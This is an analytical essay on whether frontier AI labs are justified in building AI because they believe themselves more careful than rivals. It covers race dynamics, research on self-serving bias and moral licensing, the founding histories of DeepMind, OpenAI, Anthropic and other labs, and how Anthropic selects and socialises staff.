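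As evidence, Anthropic notes in its announcement of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the latest major revision of its frontier safety framework, that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first one. Some companies also introduced filters against requests related to biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks.

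The order of events fits Anthropic's account, but Dubach (2026) notes in *Two Anthropics* that the labs may have developed similar rules in parallel because they faced the same pressure from regulators. He proposes comparing how quickly rivals adopt safety practices with how quickly capabilities spread between labs, and thought in May that capabilities were spreading faster. The comparison is sensible but hard to make fairly, because a rival can copy the form of a safety framework in weeks without giving it any power to stop a release.

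Influence also reaches some labs much later than others. *Don't rely on a race to the top* observes that Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic's, and argues that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that every lab acts safely. A single careless lab might be enough to cause a catastrophe. The essay concedes that Anthropic doesn't seem to have claimed that a race to the top is sufficient, and concludes that regulation has to raise safety standards among the least careful developers.

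It is also unclear how close to the front a lab has to be to have influence. *Use its voice to make people take AI risk more seriously* suggests that Anthropic could deliberately stay a little behind, since a somewhat worse model might earn nearly as much. Anthropic's leaders evidently disagree. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company's share filing claims that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed in using AI to build better AI. A company looking for investors was unlikely to tell them that second place would be enough. But if the claim is true, Anthropic can only have influence as a leader by pursuing the kind of progress that could most increase the danger.

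### Who is the most careful?

The claim that a lab is more careful than others depends most on how the lab sees itself. Outsiders can count a lab's competitors or compare the dates of safety frameworks, but nobody can measure c. There has been no AI catastrophe, so there are no accident rates to compare. Founders know their own intentions and remember their own anxious discussions, but they know their rivals mainly from a distance or from having fallen out with them. In the worked example, the decision depends on whether the lab's risk is 12% or 18%, and no existing evidence could show which is right.

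The argument for building AI despite fearing it only requires a lab to be more careful than whoever would take its place. If five labs each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, but several could still be more careful than their replacements if those replacements were reckless enough. The requirement gets harder to meet with each careful lab that joins, because that lab becomes part of the alternative. OpenAI's founders only had to be more careful than Google. Anthropic's had to be more careful than some mixture of Google and OpenAI, and by the time Musk founded xAI, the mixture included Anthropic. Each new lab also added a competitor to the race, whether or not it was right that it was more careful.

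People are generally bad at this kind of comparison. In *Are We All Less Risky and More Skillful Than Our Fellow Drivers?* (Svenson, 1981), 88% of American students placed themselves in the safer half of drivers in their group. People judge even less accurately when they have something at stake. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues, 1995) shows how self-serving bias, the tendency to judge in one's own favour, arises. Pairs of students read the papers from a lawsuit over a road accident, with one as plaintiff and the other as defendant, and predicted what a judge would award. Accurate predictions earned a bonus, yet plaintiffs predicted higher awards than defendants did. The gap was much smaller when the students learned their roles only after reading the papers. Of the pairs who knew their roles from the start, 28% failed to reach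 a settlement, compared with 6% of the others.

Knowing about the bias doesn't remove it. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), by Babcock and Loewenstein, describes later experiments in which warning participants about the bias didn't bring the two sides' predictions closer, because people mostly expected their opponents to be biased. Asking them to list the weaknesses of their own case did help. Anthropic candidly wrote in its core views that "perhaps we're biased by our work", but it was referring to its forecast of rapid progress, not its own carefulness. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, an Anthropic employee who holds shares in the company wrote that this didn't affect their decisions very much, which may be true but is also what a biased person would say.

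The experiments involved students arguing over a small sum, so the results may not apply to executives deciding whether to train a model. Bias also doesn't show that a belief is false. Some lab has to be the most careful, and it may well be one of those that say they are. Still, the experiments suggest giving little weight to a lab's confidence in its own care, because its leaders took on their role long before they had seen all the evidence.

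A second line of research concerns behaviour rather than judgement. Moral licensing is the tendency of people who have done something good, or been reminded of their goodness, to allow themselves something worse. *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) found that people who had just rejected sexist statements were then more willing to favour a man for a stereotypically male job. At a lab, pride in the safety team could make staff more willing to accept a risky launch, so their belief that c is low could itself raise c.

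The evidence for moral licensing is much weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Blanken and colleagues (2014) tried three times to replicate well-known findings that people become less generous or cooperative after writing about their own good qualities, and failed to find the effect. A year later, Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg combined 91 studies and found a modest average effect of about 0.3 standard deviations, with larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones. Kuper and Bott's *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (2019) corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. One method reduced the estimate to about 0.18 and another to roughly zero.

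*License to Ill* (Ormiston and Wong, 2013) studied 49 large American firms and found that those with better records of social responsibility later behaved more irresponsibly, especially if their chief executives made a public display of being moral. This is only weak evidence that AI labs would do the same, because the sample was small and the firms differed in many other ways. Self-serving bias is the better-supported reason to distrust a lab's opinion of itself.

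### Speeding up the race

Critics of Anthropic say that its founders have already accelerated AI a great deal. Some of the facts come from Anthropic itself, which writes in its core views that several members of its founding team worked out scaling laws in 2019, showing that AI improves predictably with more computing power and data. This team then led the effort to train GPT-3, an early large language model. They did that work at OpenAI, so it is better evidence of the founders' judgement than of Anthropic's own effect.

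*What could be more topical on the EAF* makes a more direct charge about Anthropic's later conduct. It alleges that the company's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier, and that the company then released models it described as doing so. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in late 2025, thinks there is at least some evidence that investors got that impression, and that breaking such a commitment would be a bad sign (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith, 2025). But he also thinks the company's early reluctance was genuine, because it made sacrifices to hold back, and that giving up a sincere reluctance is different from breaking a promise. This is a fair defense of the founders' honesty, but it doesn't help their argument for building AI, because a lab that holds back at first and later stops doing so adds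 to the race whatever it originally intended.

In September 2026 Amodei called the pace of AI a "warning sign that we need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a warning* (2026). Two months later, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. In Constantin's *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (2026), Amodei defended the company by saying it had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms controlled by the Chinese state.

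Anthropic's main reply, though, is that slowing down alone would not work. In the February 2026 version of its scaling policy, Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. The company admitted this situation had not yet arisen. In a later copy of the policy, it said it could not commit to unilaterally following its own recommendations for the industry.

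This reply depends on the belief that powerful AI is coming anyway, which may have been less true when the labs first acted on it. The journalist Karen Hao argued in *Empire of AI* (2025) that before ChatGPT, no other company in Silicon Valley or China was willing to spend so freely on ever-larger models. By 2026 many were, partly because labs that held the belief had shown them what was possible, so the belief is now much easier to defend. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", and the same could be true of the belief that the AI race is inevitable.

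Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of halting the race to superintelligence, doesn't dispute that the circumstances are bad. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he writes that he is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one could do it more safely than the competition. But he is sure that anyone who takes on this responsibility has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances. By this standard, a lab that says it can't stop the race should work as hard to make a collective stop possible as it does to stay ahead.

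Carlsmith discusses the comparison of the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by racing even though all would be better off if nobody did. On this view, perhaps a careful lab should do what it would want every lab to do, and stop. He replies that some developers appear determined to continue whatever others do, so they would not stop if a careful lab did. This is a good reason for Anthropic not to shut down alone, but a much weaker reason for labs that say they fear AI to race each other.

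### Principles for people who may be wrong

William Saunders spent three years on teams at OpenAI that worked on controlling advanced AI, and later resigned. He starts from the possibility that someone persuaded by the argument has deceived himself. In *Principles for the AGI race*, he imagines being a 1940s physicist who joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler from getting the atomic bomb first, and then watched his own side use it on Japan. Choosing whatever seemed to have the best consequences would not have protected him, because plausible arguments of that kind supported both joining the project and using the bomb. He therefore looks for rules that would still work if he were biased, misinformed or under someone else's influence.

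Saunders defines racing as doing something that would otherwise be bad for the world because it improves your chance of winning and you think your victory would be better than a rival's. A lab can meet this definition even if its haste doesn't affect how fast others move. Saunders wants such a lab to write down in advance the conditions under which it would stop, and to keep checking how close its rivals are so that it doesn't race against competition that isn't there. He also wants it to seriously attempt alternatives such as negotiation, and to have people without a financial interest review the largest risks. A lab that stopped could stay open and work on making its existing models more reliable instead of making its models more capable.

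He also asks for a wide margin of error. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not justify a decision that puts others at serious risk, though benefits ten times as large might. In the worked example with a careful lab, the benefit is 2.4 points and a race that adds two points does 1.4 points of harm, a ratio of about 1.7. To reach ten, the lab would have to be confident that it added less than about 0.35 points to the risk, which no lab could know.

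A defender can answer that these rules bind only people conscientious enough to adopt them. If careful labs insist on a tenfold margin and careless ones don't, the careless ones will lead. This objection has some merit against the margin, but much less against the other rules. Writing down when it would stop, or finding out how far behind its rivals are, would slow a lab down very little.

Other critics doubt that the labs are making an honest mistake. They see safety talk as cover for seeking power, though not always deliberately. They think a lab does safety work while it requires little sacrifice and drops it when it gets in the way, and that its staff find reasons, which they sincerely believe, why the change was responsible. This suspicion is hard to dismiss because the argument for taking part in AI development can justify raising more money, training a larger model or accepting a customer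 the lab once avoided.

If these critics are right, labs should never make a serious sacrifice. Dubach offers a possible counterexample. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it offered Amodei the top job or a merger with Anthropic, and he declined both. Dubach thinks Amodei could not have given up more to show he was sincere. His refusal seems like weaker evidence than that, since OpenAI was in turmoil and he kept control of his own company. Anthropic's refusal in 2026 to drop its limits on military use, which led to a court fight with the US Department of Defense, is harder for these critics to explain. They can still say that it won the company admirers, but if they count every sacrifice that turns out well as public relations, no evidence could count against their view.

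### Joining despite doubts

Carlsmith accepts much of the case against the labs. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in the double digits, and thinks Anthropic itself could play an important part in that. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. Nor does he think the ordinary benefits of AI, such as better medicine, currently justify the risk. He thinks the only viable justification is that someone else would build it anyway, but adds that people can misuse this argument, for example when they simply want to be part of the action.

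He still joined, to help design Claude's constitution. His first reason is a version of the argument for taking part. He thinks labs are unusually well placed to study frontier models, demonstrate dangerous behaviour and support regulation, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he warns that this comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise do, and that the company may already employ too large a share of the people working on AI safety.

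Carlsmith's second reason would hold even if Anthropic were bad for the world. He thinks a person can do more good than harm inside an organisation that does more harm than good, so what matters is the effect of his own work. Some readers replied that he had written a good case against taking the job, and one suggested he could do more by campaigning for an international treaty. He had considered working outside the labs, and thought the world needs both restraint and better safety methods.

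He also took precautions that fit the results of the bargaining experiments. He had published many of his views before he had a stake in the company, and he planned to manage his finances so that he could leave. He distrusts any hope that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business. He writes that a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone, and that he wishes he were more confident it would.

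Carlsmith's second reason applies to almost anyone with useful skills, whatever they think of their employer, so a lab can recruit people who doubt it should exist. Counting the worried experts on its staff is therefore a poor way to estimate how many of them believe it is the careful lab.

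## Where did the labs' beliefs about themselves come from?

The argument for taking part is older than most of the labs that use it. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI launched that December. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against the company. Altman was not writing for customers or regulators, but he was trying to interest a billionaire who was well known to fear AI.

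Most of what outsiders know about the labs' beginnings comes from interviews founders gave once they had a company to defend. Private emails and dated announcements help check those accounts and sometimes contradict them.

### Each lab against the last

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, which few researchers then took seriously. With no rival lab to define themselves against, they contrasted DeepMind with universities and ordinary technology firms. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, a forum that hosted many of the early debates about dangerous AI, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the founders got Google to promise to set up an ethics board and not to use their technology for military purposes. They evidently believed that a careful lab could use a contract to constrain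 a powerful owner.

Musk had invested in DeepMind but did not share that confidence. In February 2016 he told his OpenAI co-founders that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, given its philosophy of one mind ruling the world. OpenAI had launched as a nonprofit, with no need to make money for shareholders, which was the clearest way to differ from DeepMind, a division of Google.

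The founders soon applied the same suspicion to one another. In September 2017 they were negotiating over a for-profit company that Musk wanted to control. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and co-founder Greg Brockman. He reminded Musk that OpenAI was meant to prevent an "AGI dictatorship" of the kind Musk feared from Hassabis, and objected that Musk's terms would allow Musk to become the dictator. He also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Musk left the board a few months later. Sutskever and Brockman had an interest in keeping power for themselves, but they made their case in private and risked losing the support of OpenAI's most important donor, so their message is better evidence of a sincere belief than anything in OpenAI's public announcements.

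Seven OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan that the group left mainly because its members thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and were not trustworthy enough to control a technology as powerful as AI. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product.

The two most recent labs in the chain are xAI and Safe Superintelligence. Musk registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023. Thirteen days later an open letter appeared with his signature, calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The letter fits his claim that he would rather pause but couldn't, but a late starter also gains if the leaders stop. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, left OpenAI the following May and co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company promised to build only one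 product, a safe superintelligence, and to protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. Its founding statement didn't name OpenAI, but most readers probably saw the comparison.

### Principle or quarrel?

Personal conflict is a less flattering explanation for these splits, and a founder who has lost an argument about who should be in charge will naturally prefer to remember it as one about safety. Some of Nolan's sources said bad relations between Altman and Dario Amodei contributed to the break. Sutskever's 2017 email was about power and titles as well as the fate of humanity.

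Public statements from the time of the Anthropic split don't establish whether it was over trust. In December 2020 OpenAI announced that the departing group expected to do less product development and more research. Anthropic's first funding announcement, the following May, described research into reliable and steerable AI and contained no criticism of OpenAI. In 2024 Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had not left over commercialisation or OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, and that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision. People leaving an employer have good reasons to be polite, so the lack of public criticism in 2020 and 2021 doesn't show that the distrust came later. It does mean that the evidence for a break over trust is mainly what people have recalled since.

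Principle and personal dislike are also hard to separate here, because the principle was about people. Someone who believes that AGI will give its makers enormous power has to ask whether a particular chief executive should have it, and asking is unlikely to make them like him more. What the founders did next is better evidence. A purely personal quarrel would probably have led them to build much the same company under new management, while a dispute over principle should have led them to make the new company different even where that required sacrifices.

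Anthropic was a mixture of the two. Research on other start-ups suggests that some copying was likely. *Cultural Spawning* argues that founders bring parts of their former employer's culture with them, to varying degrees. *Falling Not Far from the Tree* found that a start-up's practices overlapped almost 10% more with those of its founder's old employer than with those of other established firms. Founders were most likely to copy practices that were clearly defined and useful to a small company. Anthropic's founders kept OpenAI's bet on ever-larger models, but they also held back Claude's release in 2022, which a quarrel with Altman can't explain.

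Another founding story has a disputed date. Musk has traced OpenAI to an argument with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who called him a "speciesist" for preferring humans to machines. The argument took place at a birthday party, in 2013 according to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk and in the summer of 2015 according to The New York Times. If the Times is right, Altman proposed the lab to Musk before the argument that supposedly inspired it.

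OpenAI's name can mislead people about what its founders believed. In January 2016, less than a month after the launch, Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that the lab should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was right in the short term, and perhaps the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". Many critics think OpenAI abandoned a founding commitment to publish its work, but for these founders, openness was at least partly a way to recruit people from the start. Many of the people it attracted probably took it for a principle.

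### Californian optimism

The founders inherited their ideas about technology and power. Two British media theorists, Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, described an earlier version in their 1995 essay *The Californian Ideology*. They argued that Silicon Valley had combined the free spirit of the hippies with the ambition of young entrepreneurs through a shared faith in technology. People who held this faith expected computers and networks to give power to individuals, and government to become unnecessary. Barbrook and Cameron thought this view was historically wrong, since public money, much of it military, had paid for the early development of computers and the internet. They also thought it allowed people who were benefiting from the new technology to ignore those who weren't.

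Fred Turner, a historian of media at Stanford, gave a more detailed account in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006). He followed Stewart Brand, who in 1968 began publishing the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools and books for people setting up communes. Brand later helped found an influential early online community, and members of his circle wrote for *Wired* magazine. Turner separates the people who moved to communes from the protesters of the 1960s. The protesters wanted to change society through politics, while the commune members had given up on politics and hoped to change it with better tools and a shared way of thinking. The commune members also admired ideas about information and self-regulating systems from military research. So the hippies and the engineers had more in common from the beginning than Barbrook and Cameron suggested.

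OpenAI's founders resembled the communards in one important way. They worried about a technology that might endanger everyone, and their main response was to gather a small group of talented people and build it, which might seem odd to people outside this tradition. In his 2015 email, Altman proposed a Manhattan Project for AI and only then promised to support regulation.

The Californian tradition explains much less about how the labs differ from other firms. Thousands of Silicon Valley companies have claimed that their products would empower people, but very few have warned that those products might kill everyone, so the labs got that fear from somewhere else. DeepMind's founders were also in London, and had come to AGI through neuroscience, computer games and theoretical computer science.

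### The AI safety community

Many of these beliefs came from a small group of writers who were thinking about superhuman AI long before useful chatbots existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of such an AI, but then concluded that it would probably be disastrous unless someone first worked out how to make it safe. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought similar arguments to a much larger audience with *Superintelligence* (2014). In February 2015, three months before his email to Musk and before he had a lab to justify, Altman recommended Bostrom's book on his blog and wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

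The people issuing the warnings also helped start the labs. Hassabis and Legg met Peter Thiel, an early backer of DeepMind, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given millions to AI risk research, invested in DeepMind and later led Anthropic's first funding round. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, granted OpenAI $30 million. It disclosed that its director, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. According to Nolan, most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism.

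*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines how such a community reproduces itself. It describes several overlapping groups, interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and human extinction, that have merged into a single "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues illustrate how a person enters it with a hypothetical computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums, decides to devote her career to reducing the risks of AI, and ends up building large language models at a technology company.

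Ahmed and colleagues studied four activities that sustain the community: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. For example, someone who reads on a forum that AGI is near might decide to change career. An adviser might suggest a lab or a grant, and the new researcher's work could then become evidence in the forum's next debate. Outsiders are also paid, through prizes, to work on questions that the community has chosen. Members then carry the ideas into companies, universities and governments.

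Money can make all this grow quickly. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for many such projects in 2022 through his Future Fund, and led a $580 million investment in Anthropic the same year. The fund closed after his exchange went bankrupt, but Ahmed and colleagues point out that the community survived.

Their account explains well how someone can arrive at a lab already convinced that the world needs it. It explains less about the labs' decisions, because executives don't decide whether to release a model in forums or competitions. The study also appeared in a journal issue that argued, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer scientists can publish. Someone more sympathetic might have described the same forums as an unusually open place to argue, though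 the issue's point of view doesn't make the study's description wrong.

### Is the community too uniform?

Critics mean different things when they call the community too uniform. Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, objected partly to who its members are. *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (Gebru, 2022) described effective altruism as an "overwhelmingly white male group" based largely in Oxford and Silicon Valley, and accused it of creating a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* is about institutions. It suggests that researchers worried about extinction escaped academia's bad habits but may have lost some of its strengths by building their own intellectual world outside universities.

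*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) notes that scholars have also criticised AI safety's ties to effective altruism for making the field ideologically uniform and excluding outsiders. It adds that the field has since broadened, for example into governance and the safety of whole systems. The paper's survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics found that those with technical specialities placed less value on research with human subjects and collaborated less across disciplines. Most respondents were academics, so the result may not hold inside the labs.

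The community doesn't agree about what to do. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compared effective altruists' work on AI safety, tropical diseases and cultured meat, and found "various and contested" ambitions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Some people who share that fear have founded or joined labs, while others have protested outside their offices.

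They agree much more about the premises. The leaders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all concluded that AGI was coming and could be catastrophic, but not fully independently. They read many of the same writers, some of them had the same funders, and Anthropic's founders had worked for OpenAI. For outsiders, their agreement is stronger evidence than one opinion, since each of them also had technical knowledge of their own, but much weaker evidence than three independent opinions.

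### Do founding beliefs last?

The idea that organisations keep features from their founding goes back to the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe in 1965. *Social structure and the founding of organizations*, from his selected papers, argues that people can invent only the kinds of organisation that their society makes possible at the time. Those kinds then tend to keep their basic structure, partly because it works and partly because of tradition and vested interests. His example is the building trade, whose system of specialised crafts and subcontractors took shape in European cities before the industrial revolution and survived it.

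Stinchcombe was explaining types of organisation, and his argument applies to AI labs as a type. Anthropic could become a public benefit corporation in 2021 because Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, had created that legal form in 2013. DeepMind's founders did not have that option there in 2010. Later scholars extended his argument to single firms. A founding imprint now usually means the lasting effect of the people, ideas and conditions present when an organisation began.

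The best-known test of this is the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which James Baron and Michael Hannan started in 1994. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) covers 173 young technology firms in Silicon Valley, from software and semiconductors to biotechnology. Each had at least ten employees, and the typical firm was six years old. Researchers asked a founder of each firm whether they had started with an organisational model in mind, and asked the current chief executive whether they had one now. They classified the answers by what was supposed to keep employees at the firm, how it chose them and how it coordinated their work. Of 36 possible combinations, five were common and coherent enough to count as basic models.

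| Model | What keeps people there | Whom the firm hires | What coordinates the work | Share of founders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering | Challenging work | People with the skills for the task | Peers and culture | 34% |
| Commitment | Attachment to the company | People who fit its values | Peers and culture | 13% |
| Star | Challenging work | People with long-term potential | Professional standards | 11% |
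| Autocracy | Money | People with the skills for the task | The boss | 7% |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | People with the skills for the task | Formal procedures | 6% |

The other founders had ideas that fitted none of the five models. Anthropic's early hiring from a community with shared convictions looks most like the commitment model. DeepMind, which recruited heavily from universities, looks more like the star model, which many of the research and medical firms in the sample also resembled.

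The founders' models lasted moderately well. In 44% of the firms that supplied usable figures on staff turnover, the founder and the current chief executive gave the same answers on all three points. The figure was 57% in firms where a founder was still in charge and 23% in the rest.

Firms that had changed their model lost more staff. Baron and colleagues predicted the square root of a firm's annual turnover, in per cent, from the number of points (n) on which the model had changed:

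√turnover = 2.594 + 0.660n

For an unchanged firm, this gives turnover of 2.594², or about 7% a year. For a firm that changed on all three points, it gives (2.594 + 1.98)², or about 21%. The difference is about 14 percentage points, but Baron and colleagues reported 3.9 because they squared the effect of the change by itself. The effect was nearly as strong when they controlled for firms' age, size, industry and changes of chief executive. The leavers seem to have been mostly long-serving staff, since firms that had changed more had fewer employees with at least five years' service. Higher turnover also went with slower revenue growth.

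Founders were describing their original plans years later, so hindsight could have distorted these results too. If people had adjusted their memories to fit the present, the current chief executive's model should have been the better guide to how much administration a firm had. Baron and colleagues found that the founder's remembered model predicted it and the current chief executive's did not, which is good evidence against this kind of distortion. They were less able to establish whether changes in the model came before staff losses, because they didn't know when each model had changed. A firm that was losing staff might have changed its model in response.

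A follow-up, *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006), dealt with that problem by measuring the change first and then waiting to see which firms failed. It tracked 154 of the firms until June 2001, by which time 28 had failed. Changing the founder's employment model roughly tripled the risk of failure, while bringing in an outsider as chief executive had no appreciable effect by itself. None of the firms founded on the commitment model failed, though there were only 11. Hannan and colleagues take the results as evidence that the employment model was part of a firm's identity, and that people resist changes to identity more than changes of leader.

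A shortage of money might still explain some of this. Hannan told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) that firms often changed how they managed employees to cut costs, sometimes under investor pressure during a financial crunch. Such firms were presumably more likely to fail anyway. Hannan and colleagues adjusted for revenue, but revenue is an imperfect guide to whether a start-up is about to run out of cash.

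*Set in Stone* (2026), a more recent study of corporate culture, is consistent with the Stanford results. It found that firms with strong or weak cultures tended to stay that way over the following decade, and that their initial cultures reflected the founders' backgrounds. It attributes most of the variation in culture to stable differences between firms, which it traces to their founding. But anything else about a firm that rarely changes, such as its location, would also produce stable differences.

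This evidence applies to AI labs only by analogy. The Stanford researchers asked founders how they meant to hire and manage people, not whether they thought their company should save the world. A lab could keep its founders' approach to hiring and lose their fear of AI, or the reverse. Hannan also said that growth creates tension in firms built on the star or commitment model, because bureaucracy works better at a larger size but switching to it is dangerous. Probably few of the firms in the sample grew as fast as Anthropic, and three former Anthropic employees told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture.

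It is also too early to tell whether founders have left a lasting imprint on most of the leading labs, because an imprint has to outlast the founder's time in charge. Altman still runs OpenAI, the Amodeis still run Anthropic and Musk still controls xAI, so when these labs act on their founders' beliefs, they may simply be following their current leaders' wishes. Google DeepMind may provide the first good test among the leading labs, now that Hassabis has given up its daily management.

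## How do labs pass these beliefs on to new staff?

A lab can pass on its founders' beliefs by hiring people who already share them or by persuading people after they join. Most labs probably do some of both. At Anthropic, most of the staff have joined since the start of 2025, so whether the founders' beliefs outlast them already depends on whom the company hires and what those people learn after they join.

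### Choosing believers and making them

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider explained in *The People Make the Place* (1987) how an organisation can become uniform without persuading its members to think alike. People apply to organisations whose goals and character appeal to them (attraction). The organisation picks the applicants who seem to fit (selection), and those who don't fit tend to leave (attrition). Each round makes the remaining members more alike. Schneider traced the process back to the founder, whose goals determine who is attracted first. He also warned that an organisation full of similar people may be slow to adapt when the world around it changes.

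In 1998 Schneider and three colleagues tested the idea on about 13,000 managers from 142 American organisations and found that managers in the same organisation tended to have similar personalities. They measured personality with the Myers–Briggs test, which many psychologists distrust. Also, people with similar personalities can still disagree about what their organisation is for.

Anthropic's founders are a clear case of selection. In an interview published for Stanford's business school (McDowell, 2026), the company's president, Daniela Amodei, said that most of her co-founders had reported to both her and her brother Dario at OpenAI. She said they were "sort of pre-selected" for an interest in the same thing.

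Socialisation is the process by which newcomers learn and adopt an organisation's beliefs and habits. *Toward a Theory of Organizational Socialization* (Van Maanen and Schein, 1979) argued that the results depend on how the organisation does it. An organisation can train newcomers as a group or one at a time. It can give them an experienced colleague to imitate or leave them to work things out. It can build on who they already are or try to break that down, as armies do with recruits. Van Maanen and Schein expected newcomers who had a role model and gave up some of their old identity to accept their jobs as they found them. They expected people who learned alone, informally and without a role model to be more likely to change the job.

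A lab can end up with staff who all seem to agree either by hiring people who already share its beliefs (selection) or by teaching those beliefs to new staff (socialisation). If a lab relies on selection, it will run short of believers to hire if it grows fast enough. Socialisation lets it hire from a much larger pool, but its staff may only have learned what to say at work.

For *Engineering Culture* (1992), Gideon Kunda spent about a year in the mid-1980s in the engineering division of a large American computer company. He called it Tech, and readers have generally taken it to be Digital Equipment Corporation. Managers there deliberately taught the company's culture through orientation workshops, speeches, newsletters and slogans such as "do what's right". They wanted engineers to work hard because they identified with Tech, so that nobody would have to supervise them closely. Kunda called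 this normative control, meaning control through people's thoughts and feelings rather than through rules or pay.

The engineers at Tech knew what their managers were doing. They made fun of the slogans and acted enthusiastic when expected to, but many still worked very long hours, and some burned out. Joking about the culture did little to weaken it, partly because managers could cite the jokes as proof of how open the company was. So irony among a lab's staff and applause at its company meetings are both poor evidence of whether the staff believe in the lab.

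### Getting hired at Anthropic

The most detailed first-hand account of joining Anthropic is *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026), by a former junior employee. It covers October 2022 to May 2023. Vendrov wrote down very little at the time, gives only the gist of conversations, and has altered some personal details. He warns that he remembers emotionally intense moments best and that he isn't describing Anthropic as a whole.

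Vendrov was leaning towards a two-month contract at OpenAI when one of Anthropic's co-founders invited him in for a chat. Vendrov said that government would do nothing about AI until it was too late. The co-founder replied that serious people in Washington were watching closely, that he spoke to them regularly, and that they trusted him. Vendrov now thinks this was when he decided to join. Anthropic's access to power seems to have attracted him at least as much as its caution. A recruiter then asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, as all the co-founders had. He said yes, though he was unsure whether the offer depended on it.

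Anthropic also gives every candidate a culture interview. One applicant interviewed by Mills (2026) in *Scoop* recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Interviewers also ask about a moral quandary the candidate has faced. A former employee said Anthropic suggests the questions but doesn't fully script them, which may be why other applicants remember only a general question about trading revenue for safety.

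Anthropic's culture interview is older than its question about the shares. Daniela Amodei has said that the company has had a culture interview "since day one". The Washington Post's *Inside an AI prophet's secretive visions for humanity's future* (2026), as excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), reports that even candidates for back-office and policy jobs had to take the interview, and cites a 2022 copy of the company's careers page. But two former employees told Mills that the interview did not include the question about the shares in their time, and the posts that mention the question on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, date from 2025. Anthropic may have added it as the shares became valuable enough to attract candidates on their own.

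Candidates can guess the right answer, which weakens the question as a test of sincerity. Some pay thousands of dollars for coaching and mock interviews. One person wrote on Blind that they had honestly said they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. Anyone who reads that post can prepare a better one. The interview may still be useful to Anthropic, because it puts off people who find such questions absurd. Those who get through also learn, before their first day, what their colleagues will expect them to care about.

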